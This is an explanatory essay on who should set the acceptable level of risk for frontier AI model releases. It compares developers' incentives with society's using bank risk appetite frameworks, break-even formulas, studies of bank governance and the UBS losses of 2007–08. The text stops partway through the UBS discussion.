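# Who should set the risk appetite for frontier AI when harms fall on outsiders

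## What a risk appetite is and how banks are told to set one

A risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk that a firm is willing to take to reach its own goals. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began to expect large banks to put their risk appetite in writing and have their boards of directors approve it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a comparable decision whenever they consider releasing a new model. Several have published policies, known as safety frameworks, that describe the dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. The comparison is imperfect because a bank's losses fall first on the bank, while the worst harms from a frontier model would fall mostly on people with no connection to its developer.

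Suppose a developer has finished training a model. Its safety staff estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that, within a year of release, someone will use the model to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Hardly any of the dead would own shares in the company, lend it money, work for it or buy its products. People with none of these ties are outsiders, and a loss they suffer that the firm does not pay for is external harm. The company must decide whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough to release the model.

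Risk in this sense combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave the example of a racehorse approaching a high fence in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). A spectator who calls the jump risky may think a fall is unlikely and mean only that it would be serious. For the imagined release, multiplying the number of deaths by their probability gives an average of ten deaths (10,000 × 1/1,000), though the actual number would almost certainly be zero and would otherwise be 10,000.

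The same estimate can look alarming or trivial depending on the comparison. HSE put the yearly risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed workers in industries such as mining, and at 1 in 10 million for lightning. The developer's figure is also about 1 in 1,000, but it is the chance of an event that kills thousands at once, and the miners were paid to take their risk. Averaged over the world's eight billion people, the release adds about 1 in 800 million to a person's chance of dying that year, far below the risk from lightning. Both descriptions are accurate, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) accordingly requires regulators to weigh both the risk to each individual and the wider concern that a hazard causes in society.

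People could dispute the 1 in 1,000 figure itself. Aviation and nuclear power commonly use *risk thresholds*, which are limits stated as a likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using them to inform high-stakes decisions about AI, but not to determine those decisions unless risk estimates become more reliable.

Standards bodies also differ on what is at risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, which covers the management of any organisation, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and counts opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. The banking idea of risk appetite fits the ISO 31000 definition, because it starts with what the organisation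 wants rather than with who might get hurt.

### The Financial Stability Board's Principles

The standard account of risk appetite in banking is the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board brings together national financial authorities, international institutions and central bank experts. It wrote the Principles as part of an effort to deal with banks that are "too big to fail", meaning that governments would feel bound to rescue them. When it announced the document, the Board (2013) said that many institutions had shown significant weaknesses in risk management during the financial crisis. Banks also lacked a shared vocabulary, and the same term could mean different things even within one bank.

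The Principles therefore begin with definitions. *Risk capacity* is the most risk a bank can take with its present resources without breaching its constraints, which include the capital and cash that regulators require, the limits of its own systems and expertise, and its obligations to depositors, shareholders and others. (Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.) *Risk appetite* is the level and types of risk the bank is willing to take, within that capacity, to achieve its strategic objectives and business plan. *Risk limits* are measurable ceilings that divide the appetite among business lines, subsidiaries and kinds of risk. The *risk profile* is an assessment of the risk the bank is running at a given moment.

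In a well-run bank, the profile stays within the appetite and the appetite stays within the capacity. Deloitte's *Risk appetite in the financial services industry* (2014) advises leaving a sufficient buffer between appetite and capacity. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), the current guidance from the international committee of bank supervisors, repeats the definition of appetite but adds that the bank decides the level "in advance". The addition is useful because a level set after directors have seen a profitable deal would not restrain them much.

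A bank sets out its risk appetite in a written risk appetite statement. According to the Financial Stability Board, the statement should record the assumptions behind the bank's plans and set a maximum for each material risk and for all of them together. It should include numbers that managers can convert into limits and add back up, so that the bank can compare its risk profile with its appetite. Some risks, such as damage to reputation and mistreatment of customers, are hard to measure. For these, the bank should explain why it takes or avoids them and choose an indicator to watch. The statement should also be tied to pay and be forward-looking, with stress tests that calculate what the bank would lose in a severe recession or a market panic.

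The Principles also say that banks may consult market practice when they set limits, but should not simply adopt their competitors' limits or default to the regulatory maximum.

### Who decides, who checks

Under the Principles, the chief risk officer, who heads the risk department, develops the risk appetite with the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The board of directors approves it and must then compare the bank's risk profile with the agreed levels, question managers about activities outside the risk appetite statement, and hold the chief executive accountable for breaches. The chief executive makes sure the appetite is translated into limits for each business, and sets a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of serious breaches. The chief financial officer builds the appetite into budgets and pay decisions.

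The Financial Stability Board observed that at some banks senior managers approved the risk appetite statement and the board only "received" or "noted" it. Boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better. Supervisors should therefore check board minutes for evidence that directors examined a proposal before approving it.

A chief risk officer has to tell colleagues to give up profitable business, so the officer needs some protection from them. The Basel Committee wants this officer to have no responsibility for earning revenue and, in principle, no second executive job. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. The board must approve any dismissal, and the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

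The guidance arranges these duties in "three lines of defence", a model that also appeared in the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The first line is the business units, such as a lending department or a trading desk, which take risks and are responsible for managing them. The second line consists of the risk department, which measures those risks independently and challenges the business units, and a compliance department, which checks that the bank obeys the law. The third line is internal audit, whose staff test whether the other arrangements work and report to the board. They may not examine anything they helped to design or run.

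The bank employs everyone in the three lines, but the supervisor is a public body that examines the bank continuously and can order changes. Its staff talk to the bank about any change in risk appetite, any breach of limits and any material risk that the framework misses. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to have the power to compel new policies, change the board's membership or impose sanctions if they find the bank's governance inadequate. Supervisors' expectations influence the level of risk appetite, and the chief executive is supposed to respect them, but the bank still chooses the level.

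### A worked example

A hypothetical bank has 10 billion of capital, and the law requires it to hold at least 7 billion for the business it does. It could lose 3 billion without breaching that requirement. If it wouldn't reach any other limit first, its risk capacity is 3 billion.

The directors do not want to come near that. They want to keep the bank's credit rating, and they believe the rating would survive a severe recession only if capital stayed above 8.5 billion. They are therefore willing to lose at most 1.5 billion in such a year, and this figure becomes the core of the risk appetite statement. Deloitte describes the same method, which starts with a target credit rating and uses it to set a range for the bank's capital, then a maximum loss. Management then divides the 1.5 billion into limits.

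| Source of loss | Limit on loss in a severe year (millions) |
|---|---|
| Mortgages and personal loans | 500 |
| Loans to companies | 500 |
| Bond trading desk | 120 |
| Share trading desk | 100 |
| Currency trading desk | 80 |
| Fraud, system failures and lawsuits | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,500** |

Simple addition does not account for how trouble in one business can worsen trouble in another, so the Financial Stability Board asks for stress tests of the whole bank as well as its parts. Many banks also set a warning level below each limit. In an example from Deloitte, the risk department looks more closely once a measure comes within 20 per cent of the limit, which would be at 96 million for the bond desk.

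On Monday the bond desk's estimated loss in a severe year is 90 million. Interest rates then begin to swing, and by Thursday the estimate from the bank's models has risen to 130 million. The traders have bought nothing, but the bonds they already held have become riskier. The desk is now 10 million over its limit of 120 million. The estimated loss for the whole bank has risen from, say, 1.20 billion to 1.24 billion, which is still within its risk appetite.

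The head of the desk must report the breach promptly to the chief risk officer, who may direct the desk to sell bonds or to hedge (buy something that gains value when the bonds lose it). The bank can also let the desk stay over the limit for a time, while the risk department reports the exception to the board and monitors the position. If the currency desk is using only 50 of its 80 million, management can, with the necessary approval, move 20 million of the unused room to the bond desk. The bond limit then rises to 140 million, the currency limit falls to 60 million and the total does not change. Internal auditors later check whether staff identified and reported the breach properly. The traders may also receive smaller bonuses, since the Basel Committee wants variable pay to reflect breaches.

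The limits are flexible, and Deloitte regards this as part of their purpose, which is to make people hold a documented discussion before they exceed the agreed level. This works fairly well for a bank that can reprice its bonds daily and usually sell some the next morning, but a developer cannot take back a model once it has let the public download it.

### Whose losses count

Every figure in the example is a loss to the bank. If the bank failed and credit became scarce in its home town, a shop that had never dealt with the bank might close, but the table does not include the shop's loss.

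The Financial Stability Board defines risk appetite in terms of the bank's own objectives, and risk capacity largely in terms of its own resources and obligations. Under the Principles, the bank should consider the interests of shareholders, depositors, insurance policyholders, bond investors, and "other customers and stakeholders". "Stakeholders" could include the general public, but every group specifically listed has some dealing with the firm.

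The Basel Committee does consider the public. It writes that governance should protect stakeholders' interests "in conformity with public interest", and it ranks depositors above shareholders, particularly at retail banks. It also recognises that weak governance at an important bank can harm the wider economy. But the risks it tells a bank to identify are "all material risks to the bank". Concern for outsiders explains why the rules exist, but it affects the bank's calculations mainly through the capital requirement, the 7 billion in the example, which the bank did not choose. Without such a requirement, risk capacity means little more than the amount of risk the firm can survive.

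The method gives an odd answer for the AI developer with no such requirement imposed on it. If the disaster would bankrupt the company, the statement would record a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the company. The directors of a young technology firm could reasonably accept that, since such firms often run much higher odds of failure. The 10,000 deaths would count only so far as they led to lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, so the firm has reason to accept more risk than the people exposed to it would.

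### Two meanings of "tolerance"

Writers on AI often use the term "risk tolerance", but not always in the same sense. *Framing Risk* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, which is nearly the same as what banks call risk appetite. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance, and it leaves organisations to define a reasonable one where no established guidelines exist. However, it advises them to stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently.

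Under HSE's 2001 definition, a risk is tolerable if "society as a whole" is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled, though some people may still object. Tolerating a risk differs from accepting it, because people who tolerate a risk keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. HSE's earlier document on nuclear power reasoned that individuals do not choose to bear major industrial risks. It concluded that the people who bear the risks should make the final judgments, with the best technical advice available, through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes. A decision by a company's board, even a conscientious one, does not meet that standard.

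Both meanings can appear in one document. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) first describes risk tolerance as a level that developers set and commit not to exceed, and a few lines later as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Bankers have also used the term inconsistently. Deloitte found firms using "tolerance" to mean the most risk a firm could take within its capital and obligations, the acceptable amount of a single kind of risk, or the same thing as appetite. The Financial Stability Board avoided the word for clarity.

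The ambiguity is harmful in AI because a developer that announces a "risk tolerance" of 1 in 1,000 may give the impression that others have agreed to it. From here on, *risk appetite* means only what a firm is willing to risk for its own goals. *Societal risk tolerance* means the level of risk that a society, through some accepted procedure, agrees to bear from an activity.

Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the acceptable level of risk from AI through democratically legitimate processes. Without regulation, they think developers should publish a figure, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. A figure reached this way would be better informed than one the developer chose in private, but it would still be a risk appetite, because the developer could overrule everyone it consulted.

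## Why a firm accepts more risk when others bear the loss

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it fails, its shareholders lose their investment, but under limited liability they do not have to pay its remaining debts. Other people bear any harm beyond the company's value. A firm that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore treat a disaster costing ten times its value as no worse than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

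### The two break-even points

Suppose a firm must decide whether to release a model. The release will earn the firm B, but with probability p it will cause a disaster with total harm L, including the firm's own losses. The firm is worth W, so the most it can lose is min(L, W), the smaller of L and W. The release also has benefits X for other people, since customers may get more from the model than they pay for it.

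On average, the firm gains B and loses p × min(L, W). It comes out ahead when

p < B / min(L, W)

Society as a whole gains B + X and loses p × L. It comes out ahead when

p < (B + X) / L

Let B be 10 billion dollars, W 500 billion and L 5 trillion, and leave X at zero for now. These figures are illustrative. The firm breaks even at a disaster probability of 2 per cent (10/500), and society at 0.2 per cent (10/5,000). At a probability of 1 per cent, both expect to gain 10 billion, but the firm expects to lose 5 billion and society 50 billion, so the firm proceeds even though society expects a net loss. Global Solutions Initiative's *Addressing excessive risk taking in the financial sector* describes the same pattern at large banks, which can pursue ventures with a positive expected value for investors and a negative one for the public.

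If the disaster were ten times worse, society's break-even probability would fall to 0.02 per cent, but the firm's would stay at 2 per cent because it would already lose everything in the original disaster. A poorer firm has more reason to gamble. For the same gain, a developer worth 50 billion would accept a 20 per cent chance of the original disaster, while one worth 5 trillion would accept only 0.2 per cent, the same as society.

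The derivation assumes that the firm keeps B even after a disaster. Dropping that assumption barely changes the firm's break-even, which becomes 1.96 per cent. The derivation also assumes that everyone cares only about average outcomes. Many people would want a lower limit on the risk of a rare but enormous loss, which would widen the gap.

L is the weakest part of the calculation. Economists can put a price on a small reduction in risk by looking at what people pay for safer cars or the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs, but those people expect to live and spend the money. No sum compensates the dead, and a disaster that killed most of humanity would leave no economy in which to measure the loss. At an assumed 10 million dollars a life, L corresponds to 500,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would come to only 100 billion dollars, which this firm could pay in full, so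 both break-even points would be 10 per cent. By this calculation, a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000 people would be acceptable in exchange for 10 billion dollars in profit, and few people would agree with that. The formulas are useful for comparing the firm's incentives with the public's, but a probability below society's break-even point can still be unacceptable.

The difference between W and L also appears in what companies tell investors. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company said little about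 the risks to people other than investors. This is roughly what one would expect, since an S-1 is meant to help people decide whether to buy shares.

### Agreement on machinery, disagreement on appetite

Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, applied this reasoning to banks in a 2014 speech, *Corporate Governance and Prudential Regulation*. He argued that shareholders and regulators want much the same things from risk management, including reliable information systems, directors who understand the business, and a capable risk committee, because a trader who makes an unauthorised bet can hurt the owners as well as the public. He saw the possible conflict in "substantive decisions on risk appetite" rather than in the architecture of risk management.

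Tarullo gave two reasons for the conflict. Depositors and lenders may supply money too cheaply to a risky bank because they expect the government to protect them, which makes B in the formula larger than it should be. A large bank's failure can also damage the rest of the economy, so L exceeds what the bank's own investors lose. The second reason applies to frontier developers, but the first mostly does not because they do not take insured deposits.

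If Tarullo is right, better risk management alone will not close the gap. A developer could employ excellent safety researchers, give them real independence and put their findings before an attentive board. The board would then know that the chance of disaster was 1 per cent, where a careless firm would have guessed. But a board that served only the owners would still approve the release, because 1 per cent is below the 2 per cent the owners would accept. Better risk management does help an outside authority that has set its own limit, because the authority can better judge whether the firm is within it.

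Such a limit is hard to set. Tarullo noted that a regulator can measure and cap the density of soot in a power plant's emissions, whereas banks take risks more or less continuously and no single number covers them all. He doubted that regulators could write a rule fixing a bank's whole risk appetite, and described partial substitutes. For example, the Federal Reserve stops a large bank from paying shareholders if the payment, added to the losses projected in a stress test, would leave the bank with too little capital.

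### Shareholders who own everything else too

The formula treats the firm's owners as a single party, but most shareholders in a large company also own shares in many other companies. Armour and Gordon, in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), argue that this reverses the usual view of what shareholders want.

Managers are usually thought to take too little risk, because their jobs and reputations depend on one firm, whereas investors who hold shares in many firms lose little if one fails. Companies therefore pay managers in shares and options to encourage them to take more risk, and US courts rarely hold directors liable for business decisions that turn out badly. Armour and Gordon accept this reasoning for most firms, but argue that it doesn't hold when one firm's failure damages others, because investors can't avoid that loss by spreading their money.

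In their example, a bank has shares worth a million dollars. A manager owns half, and widely invested shareholders own the rest, along with 100 million dollars of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90 per cent chance of earning 333,000 dollars and a 10 per cent chance of wiping out the bank. The expected profit is about 200,000 dollars, and the manager's share is half of that. But if the bank fails, share prices across the market drop by 10 per cent, which would cost the other shareholders 10 million dollars. Their expected loss in the market is therefore 1 million dollars. Even with their 100,000 dollars of expected profit from the bank, the strategy leaves them 900,000 dollars worse off on average.

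The bank's share price would still rise. An investor who sold the bank's shares would give up part of the expected profit and remain exposed to the crash, so holding them is the better choice even for investors the strategy harms. A manager at the bank who watches the share price would conclude that shareholders approved. Fund managers could object, but clients judge them against competing funds, whose portfolios would also fall in the crash.

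An AI disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt a pension fund in much the same way whether or not the fund owned shares in the developer. The fund therefore has a financial reason to want a lower risk appetite than the developer's founders might choose. But it would still count only losses to its portfolio, so it would give no weight to losses to people who own no shares, or to deaths that left company profits intact.

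Armour and Gordon are also more cautious about extending the argument beyond finance. A bank's collapse itself causes the wider harm, so governments often rescue the bank. With a nuclear accident or an oil spill, the harm comes first and may then bankrupt the firm. Victims of direct physical harm can sue, and the government is more likely to threaten the company than to save it. An AI-enabled attack would resemble an oil spill in these respects. But courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses, and a footnote in the article gives defective software as an example of a non-financial product that could cause such losses. A company worth $500 billion also could not pay $5 trillion in damages.

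### Evidence from banks

If shareholders want more risk than managers do, banks that give shareholders more influence should take more risk. Researchers could use the 2008 financial crisis to test this.

In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) summarised their study of why some large banks' shares fell further than others between July 2007 and December 2008. The sample was 164 banks in 32 countries, each with assets above $50 billion, according to Todesco in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*. The average bank's shares fell 52 per cent. The average fall was 85 per cent in the worst-performing quarter of banks and 15 per cent in the best-performing quarter, although the worst performers had earned higher returns than the best in 2006.

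The researchers scored how closely each board followed practices thought to favour shareholders, such as independence from management. Banks with higher scores did significantly worse in the crisis. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), gives the size of the effect for a smaller sample of 98 banks in 20 countries. Among banks in the same country, each extra point on the board score went with a return about 5 percentage points lower. The quarter of banks with the worst returns scored about 3 points higher than the quarter with the best, so board scores might account for about 15 of the 71 percentage points between their returns.

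Beltratti and Stulz suggest that either the conventional idea of a good board is wrong, or shareholder-friendly boards did what shareholders wanted and took risks that the market rewarded until 2007. They favour the second explanation because banks with high returns in 2006 later lost the most. Stulz (2012) adds in a set of slides that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006. This makes it less likely that these banks were just unlucky, but the main study measures shareholders' losses, which are only loosely related to harm to outsiders.

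Government bailouts are a closer measure of cost to the public. Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021), in *Management insulation and bank failures*, used legal provisions to measure how well bank managers were protected from shareholder pressure in 2003. Banks with better-protected managers were less likely to need a bailout in 2008 and 2009. An earlier version, *Shareholder Empowerment and Bank Bailouts*, put the difference at roughly 19 to 26 percentage points for US commercial banks with fully protected managers.

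A bank's ownership matters as well as its board. In *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, Laeven and Levine (2008; final version 2009) studied up to 296 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. They compared the largest owner's share of a bank's profits with the bank's safety margin, which is how far profits would have to fall, relative to their usual variation, to wipe out its capital. When the owner's share was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the margin was about a third smaller. Among banks in the same country, the effect was about half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

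Risky banks might attract large owners because scattered shareholders have trouble monitoring such banks, and this would produce the same correlation. Laeven and Levine tried several statistical methods to rule this out and got similar results, but they urge caution about cause and effect. They also found that stricter capital rules were associated with less risk at banks without a large owner and more risk at banks with a powerful one. Owners may have been trying to recover the profits the rules cost them.

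The later work on the crisis does not fully agree. In slides for the larger study, also called *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Beltratti and Stulz reported that having a controlling shareholder made no significant difference to crisis returns, and that banks with more insider ownership seemed to take less risk. Together, the studies support fairly well the claim that shareholder pressure raises a bank's risk appetite. Their findings on large owners are less clear, and none measured how much risk would have been best for society.

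### What could narrow the gap

The simple formula may exaggerate the problem for AI for several reasons. The table applies each one to the base case, again with made-up figures, and the assumptions follow.

| Assumption | Firm breaks even at | Society breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 2% | 0.2% |
| A disaster would cost the firm only 100 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| The disaster would also kill all 5,000 staff, and the firm counts their lives | 1.8% | 0.2% |
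| Leaders count a tenth of outsiders' losses as their own | 1.05% | 0.2% |
| Outside benefits are 90 billion | 2% | 2% |
| Outside benefits are 200 billion | 2% | 4.2% |
| Holding back would cost the firm 50 billion in business lost to rivals | 12% | 0.2% |
| Even odds that a rival would release instead, with a 1% risk | 2% | 0.6% |

A developer that caused a disaster would damage its reputation and lose customers even if no court ordered it to pay. Anthropic evidently treats reputation as a financial risk, since Nolan found the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks listed for investors. Governments can add to the pressure. Armour and Gordon recount that after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government let BP know that it might lose its licences to drill, and BP later recorded charges of 42.7 billion dollars.

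A company's reputation is part of its value, and the base case already assumes that the firm loses all 500 billion, including every future sale. If lawsuits alone would cost the firm 100 billion, its break-even is 10 per cent. Adding the loss of reputation can lower that to 2 per cent, but not to 0.2 per cent.

The people who run an AI company could die in a disaster it causes, and there is some evidence that personal exposure makes managers careful. Tarullo thought old-style bank managers, who had more to lose from a bank's failure than its shareholders did, were closer to what regulators wanted. In a study of US national banks in the 1890s, before federal deposit insurance, Calomiris and Carlson found that banks whose managers owned more of the shares aimed for a lower risk of default. But Laeven and Levine found that having the founder or a descendant on the board did not change their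 results.

Employees' fear for their own lives adds relatively little to the loss a firm weighs. If the firm has 5,000 staff and values each of their lives at $10 million, their deaths add $50 billion to the $500 billion it already stands to lose. A disaster that killed 10,000 strangers would probably spare the staff. Concern for outsiders could raise the firm's effective loss much more. If the leaders treated a tenth of outsiders' losses as their own, it would rise to $950 billion, and if they counted all of them, the firm's break-even would equal society's. The founders' character is therefore important, particularly at Anthropic, where they will keep control through a special class of shares, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

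Conscientious people can also disagree about what the danger requires of them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. That estimate covers AI in general, so it cannot be compared directly with the break-even for one release. Still, it suggests some people will work at a frontier developer while believing the technology could well kill them.

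One objection is that a model may also benefit outsiders, which raises the risk society would accept and can reverse the conclusion. If a model helped doctors find a cure, its developer might earn only a small part of the cure's value. The two break-even points meet when outside benefits, X, equal B × (L/W − 1), where B is the firm's own gain. In the example, that is 90 billion, nine times the firm's gain. Above that level the firm is too cautious, and at 200 billion society would accept a 4.2 per cent risk that the firm would refuse. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a given frontier model's outside benefits exceed that level, so economic theory alone does not establish that developers release too readily.

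Benefits count against the risk only if the world would otherwise go without them, which weakens the objection. If further testing delays a cure by three months, X should be the loss from that three-month delay.

Large outside benefits also do not correct the firm's incentive to spend too little on safety. Suppose X is still 90 billion, so that the firm and society agree on when to release, and the risk is 1.5 per cent. A safeguard costing 8 billion would lower the risk to 0.5 per cent without making the model less useful. That reduction is worth only 5 billion to the firm (1 per cent of W), so it releases the model without the safeguard. The same reduction is worth 50 billion to society (1 per cent of L). However large X is, the firm values safety at a tenth of what it is worth to society. A developer may therefore be right to release a model but still spend too little on making it safe.

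Developers often argue that holding back would achieve little because a competitor would go ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own and would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its AI research.

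Competition makes the firm willing to accept more risk. If the firm would lose 50 billion in business by holding back, releasing is worth 60 billion to it and its break-even risk rises to 12 per cent. Society's stays at 0.2 per cent, because the 50 billion would go to another company.

The argument has more force when one release would replace another. Let q be the chance that a rival would step in with the same benefits, and r the rival's risk of disaster. Society should then want the firm to proceed when

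p < (1 − q) × (B + X)/L + q × r

If X is zero and there is an even chance that a rival will proceed with a model that carries a 1 per cent risk, society's break-even risk rises from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If the rival were certain to proceed, society should prefer whichever firm was safer. But the exception does not apply when a second release adds to the danger without replacing the first, which is often the case, for instance when criminals could misuse either model.

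Even where it does apply, the result depends on how much risk the rival will accept. If the rival uses its own break-even of 2 per cent and is certain to proceed, a public-spirited firm could justify any risk below 2 per cent. The rival can reason the same way about the firm. Both may be right, and each would then take ten times the risk society would choose if it could restrain them together. A common limit would remove this excuse, whereas a firm that adopts a strict limit alone may simply lose business.

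### No capital for other people's losses

When a bank's bonds fall in value, its capital takes the first loss without anyone having to sue. A partial loss of capital can also alert the bank's supervisor while the bank can still recover. Owners with more of their own money at stake have more reason to be careful, although Laeven and Levine found that this does not always work. Tarullo pointed out that capital is useful even when it fails to prevent bad risks, because it still absorbs the losses.

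A bank's capital does not repay outsiders, but a large part of the bank's losses hits the bank before it reaches them. With a frontier AI developer, outsiders are harmed first. When someone dies in an attack planned with a model, the developer loses money only if a court, a government or its customers later make it pay.

A developer's wealth is also not set aside for outsiders it might harm. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand at the time of its filing and about 800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Unlike a bank, the company does not have to hold any of that cash as capital against losses, and it can spend the money on its next model. Insurance might take the place of capital for smaller accidents, but EconoTimes reported Anthropic's warning that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. A bank can fully make up a depositor's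 loss by replacing the money, but even a full reserve would let a developer compensate only survivors, not the people its model had helped to kill.

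## How banks' own risk limits failed in 2008 and afterwards

A bank that misjudges its risks loses its own capital first, so it has a stronger reason than an AI developer to set sensible limits and keep to them. Many of the largest banks still failed to do so before 2008. The Swiss bank UBS wrote down its investments by about 42.8 billion dollars between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, more than most of its competitors. (A write-down records in the accounts that an asset is worth less than the bank had stated.) The bank's supervisor later said that the board had kept a conservative risk appetite throughout the years when UBS built up these investments.

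Most of what went wrong at UBS and other banks was poor execution, which a determined board could have corrected. These failures are still relevant to AI, because a company that cannot keep to limits that protect its own money may do no better with limits that protect outsiders.

### Boards that did not know the level of risk

The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of officials who oversaw the largest financial firms in seven countries, published one of the main accounts of how banks governed risk before the crisis, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). In early 2009 the Group had 20 of those firms rate themselves against 188 recommendations and observations from studies of the crisis. All 20 considered themselves fully in line on the roles and responsibilities of governance, and 19 on their risk committees, but only seven on identifying concentrations of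 risk.

The supervisors thought these ratings were too generous. Several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken different risks from those their boards thought they were taking. Boards reportedly approved the risk appetite that management proposed, but most firms could show little evidence that directors had helped to set it or knew how the firm's actual risks compared with it.

According to the Group, directors rarely saw the bank's limits alongside a reliable measure of possible losses, the capital the bank would need after such a loss, and the ways it could rebuild that capital. In the earlier example of a bank with 10 billion of capital, a director might learn that the estimated loss in a severe year was 1.2 billion, within the bank's appetite of 1.5 billion. The director would also need to know that the loss would leave 8.8 billion of capital, and whether the bank could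 raise more during a panic, when other banks would be trying to do the same.

Few boards were willing to add up the individual limits and state the total as the bank's overall risk appetite. Without a total, every desk can stay within its limit while the bank takes more risk than anyone intended. Pay made this worse, because many banks had set the annual bonus pool as a percentage of revenue, before subtracting the cost of the capital and borrowed money used to earn it. A trader could therefore earn a bonus on business that lost money after those costs.

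A year later, the supervisors interviewed directors and executives at 14 global firms about risk appetite. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) concluded that no firm had a complete framework. Most had a risk appetite statement, but more than half said theirs had been in force for a year or less. Many boards still took no active part in writing the statement. One director complained that he could not rely on many of his colleagues to think through difficult risk questions with him. Many firms told only staff who needed to know about the framework, partly because managers feared that junior employees would dwell too much on limits.

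Progress was still uneven when national supervisors assessed 36 banks and brokers for the Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013). Nearly half did not meet all the criteria for the risk committee's duties, and nearly half did not meet all the criteria for the risk department. In emerging and developing economies, nearly 65 per cent fell short of the risk department criteria. These grades are rough because each country's supervisors marked their own banks against fairly broad criteria, but they had little reason to make those banks look worse than they were.

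The review also found that banks in the regions hardest hit by the crisis had improved most. Many had gone beyond what their regulators asked, and the Financial Stability Board thought they may have done so to regain the confidence of markets. If so, banks learned mainly from their own losses, and a developer whose model harmed outsiders might largely avoid such losses.

### How UBS counted 50 billion dollars of securities as almost no risk

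UBS had a risk appetite, a system of limits and staff who enforced them. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how the bank still built up a position it did not understand until August 2007.

UBS's board wanted the investment bank, the division that traded securities and arranged finance for large clients, to overtake its direct competitors. It set very ambitious targets for profit and earnings but did not raise the group's risk appetite to match. Some staff told the Commission that the targets conflicted with the risk appetite, while others thought the limits left enough room for an attractive business. The bank repeatedly turned down the division's requests for higher limits and for permission to lend to heavily indebted companies. It had lost a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, so it strongly preferred securities that it expected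 to be able to sell. The refusals may have encouraged the division to look for growth in assets that looked safe by the bank's measures.

Those assets came from the US housing market. UBS bought bonds backed by mortgages, many of them *subprime*, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records. It put the bonds into a pool, called a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), and divided the pool into layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer, called *super senior*, loses nothing until the layers below it have been wiped out. Credit rating agencies gave the top layer AAA, their highest grade.

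Super senior securities were hard to sell because they paid little interest, so UBS kept those it had created. It also bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion of super senior securities from other firms, according to the bank's report to shareholders, which the finance writer Felix Salmon quoted in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

A simplified example with made-up figures shows why the top layer was less safe than it looked. In this example, the top layer covers 60 per cent of the pool, so its owner loses nothing until the pool has lost 40 per cent of its value. The pool contains bonds, and each bond is a layer of another pool, made up of mortgages. Each bond absorbs the losses between 10 and 15 per cent of its mortgage pool's value.

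| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the pool of bonds | Loss on the super senior layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 40% | 0% |
| 13% | 60% | 33% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% |

When mortgage losses rise from 12 to 13 per cent, the owner of the "safest" layer goes from losing nothing to losing a third. An AAA bond issued by a government or an ordinary company does not behave like this. The Commission found that UBS did not allow for the difference before August 2007, and that the agencies' ratings did not either.

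UBS's main measure of trading risk was *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a position should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. These estimates are usually based on past prices. The bank also relied heavily on the AAA rating of its super senior securities and treated them as adding nothing to VaR, so they did not appear in key internal reports.

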